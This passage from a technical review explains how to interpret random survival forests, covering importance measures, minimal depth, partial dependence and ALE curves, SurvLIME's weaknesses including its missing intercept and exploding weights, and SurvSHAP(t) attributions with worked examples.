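Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest*, estimate the variation by subsampling. The obvious alternative, the bootstrap, causes trouble because it duplicates people. Each tree draws its own bootstrap sample, so one copy of a person could train a tree while another copy tests it, and the test would no longer be independent. Subsampling draws smaller groups of people without replacement, which avoids duplicates. The procedure has four steps:

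1. Draw b of the n people without replacement.
2. Grow a forest on them and compute the importance of each feature.
3. Repeat this many times and take the standard deviation of the importances.
4. Multiply it by √(b/n), because estimates from a small group vary more than estimates from the full sample.

Suppose a study has 1,000 people, each subsample has 100, and a feature's importance has a standard deviation of 0.02 across subsamples. The standard error for the full study is 0.02 × √0.1, or about 0.0063. If the feature's importance in the full forest is 0.010, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.022. This importance is five times the 0.002 threshold, but the interval includes zero.

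The fourth step assumes that, apart from the scaling, importance varies in the same way in small and large samples. This is doubtful for a feature that a forest can use only when trained on many patients. In the documentation for *subsample.rfsrc*, Ishwaran and Kogalur caution that the raw subsampled values come from forests built on much smaller samples. Ishwaran and Lu tested a related estimator, the delete-d jackknife, and found it especially effective when the subsamples are small, because it corrects some of the bias.

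With many features, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. *Variable selection in social-environmental data* proposes widening each interval to a confidence level of 1 − α/p, where p is the number of features. With 20 features and α = 0.05, that level is 99.75 percent. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the forest's accuracy depends on the feature, but not that changing the feature would change survival. Correlated features complicate even the conclusion about accuracy, a problem that *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* studies in data on survival after organ transplants.

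### Minimal depth

Important features tend to split nodes near the top of the trees, where a split affects many people. Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2010), in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection for Survival Data*, use this tendency to rank features without measuring prediction error. The minimal depth of a feature in a tree is the distance from the top node to the nearest node that splits on that feature. It is 0 if the feature splits the top node and 1 if it first appears one level below. Features with a smaller average minimal depth across the forest rank higher.

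The advantage over permutation importance is that the analyst can work out what to expect from a useless feature. Suppose each node considers m randomly chosen features out of p. The chance that a given feature is among them is m/p. If it and most others are uninformative, its chance of winning the split is about 1/m. Each node therefore splits on it with a probability of about m/p × 1/m = 1/p. A balanced tree has 2^d nodes at depth d and 2^d − 1 nodes above them. The probability that the feature first appears at depth d is

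P(D = d) = (1 − 1/p)^(2^d − 1) · [1 − (1 − 1/p)^(2^d)].

The first factor is the chance that no higher node uses the feature, and the second is the chance that at least one node at depth d does. If a tree never uses the feature, D is set to the depth of the whole tree. With 100 features and a tree of depth 10, a useless feature has a 1 percent chance of splitting the top node. It most often first appears at depth 6 (25 percent), and its mean minimal depth is about 5.4. The method keeps features whose average minimal depth is below this mean. Real survival trees are unbalanced, so the paper replaces 2^d with the average number of nodes at each depth in the forest.

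The 2010 paper applied this to 19,530 patients with normal-looking electrocardiograms, 1,742 of whom died. Of 346 features, 11 passed, led by age, heart rate recovery after exercise, and exercise capacity. Forests grown on only the top 3 or top 10 features had C-index errors of 0.172 and 0.168, respectively, compared with 0.185 for all 346. The paper used the same patients to choose the features and measure the error, which somewhat favors the short lists.

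In a second test, which used a separate test set, the researchers added 500 noise features to the 17 in the liver disease trial and compared two ways of selecting features. One started from the features that passed the minimal depth threshold and added more as long as the group's joint permutation importance kept rising. The other kept features whose importance exceeded the 99th percentile of the importance of 50 further noise features. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

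| | Minimal depth | Importance threshold | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected | 8.5 | 16.4 | 517 |
| Share of noise features selected | 0.08% | 1.6% | 100% |
| C-index error | 0.164 | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Area under the Brier score curve | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.159 |

Minimal depth gave the shorter list of features, with less noise. Removing the noise features made the predicted survival probabilities more accurate but barely changed how well the forest ranked patients.

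The method can miss weak effects in small samples. In simulations with 200 people and 25 independent features, five of which affected survival, it selected 4.2 features on average when the effects were strong, with no false selections. When the effects were weakest, it selected about 0.5 on average.

Minimal depth fails when features far outnumber patients. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,023 splits, so it cannot use most of 10,000 features. By the formula above, a useless feature has a 90 percent chance of never appearing and a mean minimal depth of 9.8, just below the maximum of 10. A useful feature does little better, because if each node considers 100 of the 10,000 features, that feature is a candidate at only 1 node in 100. Useful and useless features therefore cluster at the maximum depth, which the paper calls a ceiling effect, and no threshold can separate them.

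The paper's remedy, variable hunting, repeatedly picks a few hundred genes at random, grows a forest on them, and selects genes from that set. In five cancer datasets with 78 to 240 patients and 4,751 to 8,810 genes, it selected 26 to 44 genes on average, while two competing methods used hundreds or thousands. Its prediction error was competitive but not the lowest in any dataset.

Voges, Jarren and Seifert (2023) note in *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis* that minimal depth favors features with many categories, because these offer more possible splits and so more chances to look useful by luck. Permutation importance does not have this bias. Minimal depth also depends on the splitting rule. With log-rank splitting, it can miss a feature whose early benefit and later harm cancel in the score.

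### Features whose effect reverses

Permutation importance based on the C-index can miss the same kind of feature even if the forest has learned its effect perfectly. The C-index compares people by a single risk number, and the reversal can vanish from that number. Suppose a study has one early and one late death time, and half the patients receive a treatment that protects at first and harms later. The forest predicts:

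| | Early | Late | Risk score (sum of H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, treated | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| H, untreated | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Survival, treated | 90% | 41% | |
| Survival, untreated | 67% | 55% | |

Treated and untreated patients have the same risk score, so shuffling the treatment values changes no one's rank. The C-index stays the same, and the treatment's importance is exactly zero. In real data the two phases rarely cancel completely, but even partial cancellation lowers the feature's position in the ranking.

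The Brier score avoids this because it judges the survival probability at each time separately. For n people, the score at time t is

BS(t) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ(t) · [Yᵢ(t) − S(t | xᵢ)]²,

where Yᵢ(t) is person i's status at time t (1 for alive, 0 for dead). The censoring weight wᵢ(t) is zero for people censored before t because nobody knows their status. The others get a weight of 1/G, where G is the estimated probability of remaining uncensored up to t or, for people who died earlier, up to their death. If 80 percent of people are still uncensored at t, each person known to be alive then counts 1.25 times, to make up for similar people who dropped out.

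Permutation importance at time t is the Brier score after shuffling the feature minus the original score. If the predictions in the example are correct, shuffling the treatment gives half the patients the wrong curve. A wrong curve raises a patient's expected score by the squared difference between the two survival probabilities. The importance of the treatment is therefore ½ × (0.905 − 0.670)², or about 0.027, at the early time and ½ × (0.407 − 0.549)², or about 0.010, at the late time. Because the differences are squared, they don't cancel over time, and the average importance is also positive.

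By default, *survex*, an R package for explaining survival models (Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023), computes permutation importance from the Brier score at each time. *Random survival forests with multivariate longitudinal endogenous covariates* (2022) integrates the score over a time window that the analyst chooses, such as the first two years, to get one number per feature.

Langbein and colleagues tested the approach on their simulated patients, including the treatment whose effect reverses. By the Brier score, the treatment was the most important feature at all times, a second feature with a constant effect was moderately important, and a third with no effect had no importance. These results match how they built the data. They did not compute a C-index ranking for comparison, so the only evidence here that such a ranking would have missed the treatment is the arithmetic above.

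The Cox model in the same experiment ranked the features the same way, even though it cannot represent the reversal. Importance shows that a model relies on a feature, but the model may still misrepresent that feature's effect.

A curve of importance over time also does not show when a feature acts, because importance can change while the hazard ratio stays constant. Suppose half the patients have a feature that doubles the hazard at all times. Early on, it might raise the cumulative hazard H from 0.05 to 0.10, which lowers survival from 95 to 90 percent. Later it might raise H from 1 to 2, which lowers survival from 37 to 14 percent. The feature's importance is then about 0.001 early and 0.027 later.

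Permutation importance detects a feature's effect only if the error measure is sensitive to that effect. *Random Jump Forests* (2026) makes this point about forests for patients who move between several states, such as healthy, ill and dead. Its importance score measures changes in the probability of being in each state at a given time, so a feature that changes how fast patients move between states but not those probabilities can have zero importance.

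An analyst who uses the forest only to decide which patients to see first can reasonably rank features with the C-index, because only the order of patients matters. For most other purposes, the Brier score computed at several time points is the safer choice.

### Direction and shape

None of these rankings shows whether a feature raises or lowers risk. The number of positive nodes tops the breast cancer ranking, but an importance of 0.04 would look the same if more nodes meant longer survival. Average Shapley values can also rank features, but averaging absolute values loses the direction too.

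Partial dependence curves show it. To compute the partial dependence of five-year survival on body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters), an analyst sets everyone's BMI to 20, leaves their other features alone, and averages the forest's predictions. Repeating this for 21, 22 and so on gives a curve. In general, for the value z of a feature,

PD(t, z) = (1/n) · [S(t | z, other features of person 1) + … + S(t | z, other features of person n)].

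The same calculation works for H(t) or ensemble mortality. Plotting each person's curve with the average shows whether the effect differs between people. In the simulation where the treatment effect reverses, the forest's partial dependence curves for treated and untreated patients cross before the third year, so the plot shows both the direction of the effect and when it changes.

Partial dependence can require predictions for unrealistic combinations of measurements. Setting everyone's BMI to 18, for example, assigns that value to patients whose other measurements occur only in people with severe obesity. The forest has no data on such combinations, so its predictions for them can be arbitrary. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this problem by making only small changes. The method divides the range of BMI into intervals, such as 24 to 26. For each person in that interval, it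 predicts survival at a BMI of 26 and subtracts the prediction at 24, then averages these differences across the interval. Adding the averages from the lowest interval upward gives a curve that shows change relative to a starting point, or relative to the average if the analyst centers it.

These curves can show an effect that an importance ranking misses. Tumor size had an importance of about zero in the 2008 breast cancer test. In the German trial data, the ALE curves from Langbein and colleagues show the predicted chance of recurrence-free survival falling as tumors get larger, for both the forest and the Cox model. These results are compatible because a modest effect can lower predicted survival without changing the predicted order of many pairs of patients.

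The 2008 paper ends with a study of body mass index (BMI) that shows the value of examining the shape of a feature's effect. Ishwaran and colleagues analyzed 15,586 patients who had coronary artery bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic between 1990 and 2003, with a mean follow-up of 6.5 years. Earlier studies disagreed about whether excess weight harms or protects patients who already have heart disease. Of 36 features, BMI was among the most predictive, along with age, kidney function, smoking history and the number of grafts made from an artery inside the chest wall.

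The researchers plotted the forest's predicted five-year survival against BMI, with separate panels for smoking and for levels of creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function. Survival was low in very thin patients, rose until a BMI of about 25, and then declined. A simple Cox model, with a single coefficient for BMI, would have averaged the rise and the decline. In patients with healthy kidneys (a clearance above 90 milliliters per minute), the curve was much straighter. Among these patients, smoking bent the curve more in those without a chest-wall artery graft but made no difference in those with at least one.

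The researchers take this as support for reverse causation, in which kidney disease makes patients both thin and likely to die, and low weight does not itself cause the deaths. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if low weight were harmful mainly to people with weak kidneys. Creatinine clearance is also often estimated with a formula that includes body weight, and if it was here, thin patients would have lower values for that reason alone.

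The plotted curves are smoothed averages of the patients' own predictions, not partial dependence curves, so patients with a BMI of 19 also differ from those with a BMI of 27 in age, illnesses and the other features the forest uses. Separate panels hold kidney function and smoking roughly constant, but not the other features. A partial dependence or ALE curve computed within each panel would come closer to showing the effect of BMI itself on the forest's predictions.

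## Explaining one prediction with a local Cox model (SurvLIME)

Importance rankings and partial dependence curves describe the forest across many patients, but a doctor more often wants to know why the forest predicts a poor outcome for one patient. SurvLIME approximates the forest's predictions near that patient with a Cox model and uses the Cox model's coefficients as the explanation.

SurvLIME is based on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME creates artificial cases near the case being explained by randomly changing its feature values, then runs the complex model on each. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to these predictions, giving closer cases more weight, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. LIME works with any type of model because it uses only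 inputs and outputs, but it requires each prediction to be a single number, and a survival forest predicts a curve.

Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020) solved this problem in *SurvLIME* by using a Cox model as the simple model. A Cox model predicts a whole cumulative hazard curve for each person but has only one coefficient per feature.

### The algorithm

To explain the forest's prediction for a patient with features x, SurvLIME takes five steps:

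1. Estimate a baseline H₀(t) from the training data with the Nelson–Aalen estimator, ignoring all features.
2. Generate random points x_k near x. The paper's experiments use 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.5 around the patient.
3. Run the forest on each point to get its cumulative hazard H(t | x_k).
4. Give each point a weight w_k that falls with its distance from the patient. In the paper, w_k = 1 − √(distance/0.5).
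5. Find the coefficients b for which the Cox curves H₀(t) · exp(b·x_k) come closest to the forest's curves, where b·x_k stands for b₁x_k₁ + … + b_p x_kp.

The fifth step compares the curves on the log scale, where the Cox curve becomes ln H₀(t) + b·x_k and the unknown b no longer sits inside an exponential. The forest's curve is flat between one event time t_j and the next, so the squared gap between the curves adds up interval by interval. The coefficients minimize

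Σ_k w_k Σ_j v_kj² · [ln H(t_j | x_k) − ln H₀(t_j) − b·x_k]² · (t_{j+1} − t_j).

The last factor makes long intervals count more. The extra weight v_kj equals H(t_j | x_k) / ln H(t_j | x_k), which causes problems described later in this section. The expression is quadratic in b, so minimizing it is a weighted least squares problem that a computer can solve exactly.

Without the extra weights, SurvLIME's fit is equivalent to averaging the log ratio of the forest's cumulative hazard to the baseline over time for each neighbor, then regressing these averages on the neighbors' features. Suppose the forest predicts a cumulative hazard of 0.2 for one neighbor for one year, while the baseline is 0.1, and then 0.9 for three years, while the baseline is 0.6. The log ratios are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 1.5 = 0.41, and their time-weighted average over the four years is 0.48.

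### From coefficient to importance

A coefficient depends on the feature's unit, so the coefficient for age in decades is ten times the one for age in years. In *SurvLIMEpy*, a paper on a Python package for the method, Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2023) therefore compare coefficient sizes only when all features are standardized. Otherwise they compare |b_j x_j|, the size of the coefficient times the patient's value. The R package survex reports the product b_j x_j by default, according to Spytek and colleagues. With a coefficient of 0.05 per year, a 70-year-old's age gets an importance of 3.5.

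Multiplying the coefficient by the patient's feature value removes the unit, but it compares the patient with someone whose value is zero, which for age means a newborn. Any feature coded 0 also gets zero importance. If smokers are coded 1 and non-smokers 0, smoking status can never explain a non-smoker's good prognosis, however large the coefficient. Swapping the codes would give smokers the zero importance instead, without changing the forest.

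### One coefficient for the whole follow-up

Because b does not depend on time, SurvLIME cannot show that a feature helps early and harms late. In the earlier example, treated patients have a cumulative hazard of 0.10 early and 0.90 late. Suppose the baseline is 0.25 early and 0.75 late. If treatment is the only feature, untreated neighbors have x = 0 and do not affect b, so b measures how treated patients differ from the baseline. The log ratio of treated to baseline hazard is ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.92 early and ln(0.90/0.75) = 0.18 late, but b is a single value for both periods.

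If the early phase lasts one year and the late phase five, the unweighted average is (−0.92 + 5 × 0.18)/6, or about zero, and SurvLIME would show no treatment effect. If both phases last equally long, the coefficient is −0.37 and the treatment looks beneficial throughout. Neither package solves this problem within SurvLIME. Pachón-García and colleagues list importance that changes over time as future work, and survex offers a different method, SurvSHAP(t), which is its default.

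### The missing intercept

The SurvLIME objective has no intercept, so unlike ordinary linear regression, it cannot use slopes of zero to fit a constant prediction that differs from the baseline. Suppose the forest predicts H = 2·H₀ for every neighbor, so that the feature has no local effect, and the patient's value of the feature is 4. The fit needs b·x_k to equal ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for values of x_k close to 4, so it returns a b of about 0.17. The importance b·x is then about 0.69, which attributes the whole difference from the baseline to the feature.

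With several features, the size of this error has a simple form. Assume that the neighbors' features vary independently around the patient's values with standard deviations s_j, and ignore the extra weights v. If a is the intercept that an ordinary regression would have found, leaving it out changes the importance of feature j by

a · (x_j/s_j)² / [1 + (x₁/s₁)² + … + (x_p/s_p)²].

Because the local Cox model has no intercept, its fit spreads the constant that an intercept would capture over all the features, including those the forest does not use, according to how far each value is from zero.

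Consider a forest in which the log of H rises by 0.05 per year of age and does not depend on BMI. The baseline corresponds to a 60-year-old, and the patient is 70 with a BMI of 27. The neighbors' ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, and their BMIs have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. An ordinary regression would give slopes of 0.05 for age and zero for BMI, with an intercept of −3. SurvLIME gives age an importance of 1.79 and BMI an importance of −1.26, which makes BMI look strongly protective even though it has no effect on the forest's predictions.

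The surrogate's survival curve would still look right, because the Cox curve for a patient depends on b only through the sum of the two importances, and that sum is 0.53, close to the true log ratio of 0.50. Kovalev and colleagues treat the close match between the forest's curves and the surrogate's as evidence that SurvLIME gives correct results. A match shows that the total is about right, but not whether the method divides it correctly among the features.

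Standardizing the features removes the error in this example, because the patient's values are then measured from the average and the intercept is zero, but the error can remain when a forest's predictions are flat near a patient who is far from average. The paper's simulations closely recover a Cox model's coefficients even for patients whose features are far from zero, where the printed objective should produce visible errors, so the code used for them may differ from the formula. SurvLIMEpy's objective also has no intercept. When its developers used it to explain a Cox model fitted to standardized data from a liver disease trial, it returned a median coefficient of 1.61 for a risk score whose coefficient in the model was 2.44.

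The survex code, in *R/surv_lime.R*, also fits no intercept and keeps the features in their original units, so an age of 70 enters the regression as 70, as in the example above. Spytek and colleagues write that the baseline comes from the generated neighborhood, but the code estimates it from the outcomes in the data.

SurvLIMEpy users can work around the problem because the package accepts a custom baseline. An analyst can supply the forest's curve for the patient as H₀ and express every feature as a difference from the patient's value. The neighbors then center on zero, where leaving out an intercept barely affects the slopes, and the coefficients describe how the prediction changes as the patient's features change. Because the patient's own values are now all zero, the analyst has to multiply the coefficients by a meaningful change instead, such as ten years of age.

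### Weights that explode

Kovalev and colleagues added the weight v = H/ln H because a gap between two logarithms can differ greatly from the gap between the hazards. The weight corrects for this poorly. If the gap d between ln H and the logarithm of the Cox curve is small, the gap between the two hazards is approximately H·d, so a weight of H would be enough. Dividing by ln H adds a factor that goes to infinity as H approaches 1, where ln H is zero.

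To avoid negative weights, survex adds 1.0001 to H before taking the logarithm. The table shows the squared weight on a squared gap under each formula.

| H | Survival probability | Published weight | survex weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | about 0 | 100 million |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.002 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 73 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 9,700 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 14% | 8.3 | 7.5 |

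With the published weights, a neighbor whose H is 0.99 over some interval counts about 19,000 times as much as one whose H is 0.5 over an interval of the same length. The coefficients then mostly describe the moment when predicted survival passes through 37 percent, where H = 1. In a study where nearly everyone survives, H never gets near 1, so this problem does not arise, but late times still get much larger weights. In the treatment example, the early phase has a weight of 0.002 and the late phase has a weight of 73. The coefficient becomes 0.18 regardless of how long the phases last, so the treatment appears to raise the hazard by 20 percent and its early benefit disappears. Pachón-García and colleagues use the same weights and describe no safeguard at H = 1.

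The constant in survex stops the weight from exploding at H = 1 but makes it explode at H = 0. A forest predicts H = 0 at early times, before any death in the leaves the patient reaches. The baseline is also close to zero then, so these times pull b·x toward zero, with a weight millions of times larger than that of later times.

The constant also changes the meaning of the coefficients. The code fits ln(H + 1.0001) − ln(H₀ + 1.0001), which is close to the difference H − H₀, not the log ratio, when H and H₀ are small. If the forest's H is 0.02 and the baseline is 0.01, the log ratio is 0.69, but survex fits a value of about 0.01. An analyst who reads exp(b) as a hazard ratio would conclude that the hazard had barely changed, when it had doubled. The function still draws the surrogate's survival curve with the ordinary Cox formula, H₀ · exp(b·x), so the curve would stay near the baseline.

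The October 2023 version of the code stores the gaps in a matrix with one row per neighbor and one column per time, then multiplies it by the list of interval lengths. R applies the lengths down the columns instead of across the rows, so they are matched to the wrong times. The code also searches for b with R's general-purpose optimizer but doesn't pass on the user's iteration limit. With many features, the search may stop before it reaches the minimum. SurvLIMEpy uses a solver designed for quadratic problems.

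### How near is a neighbor?

A tree's prediction changes only where a feature crosses a split, so the forest's prediction changes in steps. If the neighborhood is so small that no split runs through it, every neighbor gets the same predicted curve. A regression with an intercept would correctly show that small changes have no effect. SurvLIME's Cox model has no intercept, so it divides the log ratio among the features according to their distance from zero.

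A wider neighborhood crosses splits, but then the coefficient depends on the width. Suppose the forest's H doubles at age 62 and is flat on either side, and the patient is 60. Even with an intercept, and with neighbors spread evenly on both sides of the patient's age, the fitted coefficient varies:

| Neighbors' ages | Coefficient per year |
|---|---|
| 58.5 to 61.5 | 0 |
| 57 to 63 | 0.096 |
| 55 to 65 | 0.087 |
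| 50 to 70 | 0.050 |
| 40 to 80 | 0.026 |

The forest here predicts no change for two years and then a doubling, which a smooth slope cannot convey. *Regional Explanations* (2026), a general paper on attribution, reports that LIME has trouble finding the variables that matter locally in a piecewise model. It also criticizes the usual sampling for ignoring dependence between features, which can produce neighbors unlike any real patient. Decision trees are a common alternative to the linear surrogate and can represent a jump, but *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that their rigid splits may fit modern models badly when there are many features.

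The two packages and the original paper mean quite different things by a neighbor:

| | Original paper | SurvLIMEpy | survex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Distribution | Uniform in a ball of radius 0.5 | Normal, narrower in larger datasets | Normal, as wide as the whole dataset |
| Result reported | Coefficients | Coefficients | Coefficient times value |

The numbers are defaults, except those for the original paper, which are experimental settings. The features in that paper's simulations have standard deviations of about 3, so a radius of 0.5 is small. SurvLIMEpy multiplies each feature's standard deviation by [4/(n(p + 2))]^(1/(p+4)), a rule from density estimation, where n is the number of patients and p is the number of features. With 1,000 patients and five features, the factor is 0.44, so the neighbors are spread a little under half as widely as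 the patients.

In survex, the neighbors vary around the patient as much as the patients in the data vary around their average. The weights do little to narrow this spread, since a neighbor one standard deviation away on every feature still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the patient, regardless of the number of features. The resulting coefficients therefore describe a large part of the data, not just the patient being explained.

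ModelOriented (2023) also changed the default width in version 1.2.0 from √(0.75p) to 0.75√p, narrowing it by about 13 percent. The function's reference page, ModelOriented's *Helper functions for predict_parts.R*, still gives the old formula. It also lists a newer option that uses SurvLIMEpy's rule for the width in the weights.

Evidence from ordinary classifiers suggests that the default width matters. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) used the same 0.75√p rule and measured how closely LIME's surrogate matched random forests and two other kinds of model on two datasets. LIME had larger and more variable errors than the paper's own method, which samples from a ball around the case and fits a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The comparison is used to promote a new method, but it shows that a linear surrogate at the default settings is less accurate than it could be.

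Random sampling makes the coefficients vary between runs, especially with only 100 neighbors. SurvLIMEpy can repeat the calculation with new neighbors, ten times by default, and average the coefficients. The spread across repetitions shows how much the sampling affects them. Averaging does not correct the errors from the missing intercept or the weights, because every repetition contains them.

### Variants of the method

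Several later methods change how SurvLIME measures the distance between the forest's curve and the Cox curve. *SurvLIME-Inf* (Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov, 2020) replaces the sum of squared gaps over time with the largest gap at any time. This turns the fit into a linear program, an optimization problem that can be solved quickly. The paper reports better results than SurvLIME when the training set is very small. In the treatment example, without extra weights, this distance puts b at −0.37, halfway between −0.92 and 0.18. Unlike SurvLIME's coefficient, this one does not depend on how long each phase or the follow-up lasts, but it still does not show that the treatment's effect reverses.

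SurvLIMEpy lets users choose either distance or others from the same family. Pachón-García and colleagues found that the largest-gap version saved almost no computing time once they had written the problem in matrix form.

SurvLIME-KS accounts for the unreliable curves that a forest predicts when it is trained on few patients. It converts each predicted H(t) into the probability 1 − exp(−H(t)) that the event has happened by time t, and puts a Kolmogorov–Smirnov band around it that contains the whole true curve with a chosen probability. With 100 people, the 95 percent band extends about 0.136 on either side. A predicted H of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.39, so the band runs from 0.26 to 0.53, or from 0.30 to 0.75 on the scale of H. The method then chooses the coefficients that minimize the average distance in the worst case over all curves inside the bands. This makes the explanation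 less sensitive to errors in the forest's curves, but the surrogate is still a Cox model with one coefficient per feature.

*SurvBeX* (2023) replaces the Cox model because hazards may not be proportional, or effects linear, even in a small neighborhood. Its surrogate is the Beran estimator, a version of the Kaplan–Meier estimator that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the patient being explained. The coefficients scale how much each feature contributes to that resemblance. Because the estimator builds its curve from real survival times, it can represent curves that cross. However, because the coefficients scale distances, they can show that age matters for the prediction near this patient but not whether being older raises or lowers the risk. *SurvBeNIM* (2023) keeps the Beran estimator and uses neural networks to compute the importances.

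For models that update a patient's prediction as new measurements arrive, *DynSurvX* (2026) uses a method called JointLIME as one of its two baselines.

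## Attributing one predicted survival curve with Shapley values

SurvLIME gives each feature one coefficient for the whole follow-up, so it cannot show an effect that changes over time. *SurvSHAP(t)* (Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues, 2022) can, because it computes a Shapley value for each feature at each time point. Each feature's values form a curve that shows how far the feature raises or lowers the patient's predicted survival over time.

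### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed different amounts. For a survival forest, the features are the players and the predicted survival probability at time t is the payoff. A feature's contribution depends on which other features are already known, so its Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known.

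This requires a prediction for a patient of whom only some features are known. The method takes the known features from the patient and the rest from the background sample, a set of M people whose values stand in for the unknown ones. For a set A of known features, the average prediction over these hybrid people is

v(t, A) = (1/M) · Σ_m S(t | patient's values for A, person m's values for the rest).

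If features are correlated, some hybrids will resemble no real patient, a problem that a later section takes up. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j at time t is

φ_j(t) = Σ_A [|A|! · (p − |A| − 1)! / p!] · [v(t, A with j) − v(t, A)],

where the sum runs over all sets A that do not contain j, and |A| is the number of features in A. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when j becomes known. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in A come before j. With three features there are six orders. Feature j comes first in two of them and last in two. It comes second in the remaining two, once after each of the other features, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

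Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, list four properties that these values have at each time point:

- Local accuracy, also called efficiency: the attributions add up to the patient's predicted survival minus the average prediction for the background sample.
- Symmetry: two features that change the prediction equally, whatever else is known, get the same attribution.
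- Dummy: a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Linearity: if a prediction is the average of several others, its attributions are the averages of theirs.

For a given v, no other way of dividing the prediction has all four properties. Linearity lets software compute a forest's attributions tree by tree, which is much faster.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose a forest uses only two features, smoking and diabetes, and predicts five-year survival of 0.9 for people with neither, 0.7 for smokers without diabetes, 0.6 for nonsmokers with diabetes and 0.2 for smokers with diabetes. The four groups are equally common in the background sample, so the average prediction is 0.6.

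Consider a patient with both. If only the smoking is known, the prediction is the average over smokers with and without diabetes, (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45. If only the diabetes is known, it is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.40. With both known, it is 0.2. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Contribution of smoking | Contribution of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 |
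| Diabetes first | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.225 |

The attributions sum to −0.4, which is the patient's prediction of 0.2 minus the average of 0.6. Smoking accounts for 17.5 percentage points of the shortfall and diabetes for 22.5.

### The shape of the curves

SurvSHAP(t) repeats this calculation at every distinct event time. According to Spytek and colleagues, the survex package uses fewer points by default, namely 50 evenly spaced quantiles of the Kaplan–Meier curve and the median survival time if there is one. Krzyziński and colleagues plotted a random survival forest's attributions for one patient in a study of 299 people with heart failure. The attribution curve for ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, fell steadily, so this feature lowered the patient's predicted survival more and more over time.

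As with permutation importance, an attribution curve that changes over time does not prove that the feature's effect on the hazard changes. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, point out that attributions of survival probabilities generally vary over time even when hazards are proportional. Suppose again that half of the patients have a feature that doubles the hazard at all times, and nothing else matters. When survival without the feature is 95 percent, the attribution for a patient with the feature is −2.4 percentage points. It grows to −12.5 points when survival without the feature is 50 percent, and shrinks back to −2.4 points at 5 percent. Every attribution of S(t) starts at zero, because everyone is alive at the start, and returns toward zero if everyone eventually has the event. A constant effect on the hazard can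 therefore produce an attribution that grows and then shrinks, but a change of sign is harder to explain without a real change in the effect over time.

### Two estimators

The exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, and p features have 2^p subsets. In their 2026 paper, where they also compute interactions, Langbein and colleagues consider exact results feasible for up to about ten features. With more features, software estimates the values from a sample, and Krzyziński and colleagues offer two ways to do this.

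One way to estimate Shapley values is to draw feature orders at random. For each order, the software starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time and records how much the predicted curve changes at each step. A feature's attribution is the average of the changes recorded for it over the sampled orders. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

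The other is a weighted linear regression, known as Kernel SHAP. Each sampled subset of features is one data point. Its predictors are p indicators, equal to 1 for features in the subset and 0 for the others, and its response is v(t, A) minus the average prediction. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. A subset with s features has the weight

w = (p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)],

where C(p, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of 0.0014, a seventieth as much. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full set. These two have infinite weight, which means that the fit must reproduce them exactly, and local accuracy follows from that.

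In the two-feature example, the regression has two ordinary data points with equal weights. Smoking alone changes the prediction by −0.15 and diabetes alone by −0.20, a total of −0.35, but the two coefficients must add up to −0.40. The best fit splits the remaining −0.05 equally between them, so the coefficients are −0.175 for smoking and −0.225 for diabetes, as before.

The regression usually gets closer to the exact values for the same amount of computing. Langbein and colleagues compared common estimators in 2026 on four survival datasets with 10 to 16 features. The regression had the smallest error overall, but it became unstable with only 64 subsets. They also estimated an interaction for every pair of features, so estimating attributions for single features alone should need fewer subsets.

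### What the calculation costs

The software has to run the forest on every subset of features with every person in the background sample. The table shows the number of forest predictions for one patient with 20 features and 100 background people.

| Method | Subsets | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |
| 100 random orders | 1,902 | 190,200 |
| Regression on 500 sampled subsets | 502 | 50,200 |

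Each of these predictions requires sending a hybrid person through every tree in the forest, which may have 1,000 trees. The total number of predictions also grows in proportion to the number of patients explained. The competing-risks benchmark discussed earlier, *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models*, explains 50 people with 100 sampled subsets each. Its breast cancer data has a background of 400 people, so each cross-validation fold requires about two million predictions.

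Krzyziński and colleagues also count the number of time points as a source of computation, but for a forest it adds little. One pass through the trees returns the whole curve, and the software can average whole curves. In the regression, the matrix that turns responses into coefficients depends only on the subsets, so the same matrix can be reused for all time points. Extra time points mainly use more memory. They add more computing time for models that take time as an input and must run again for each time point.

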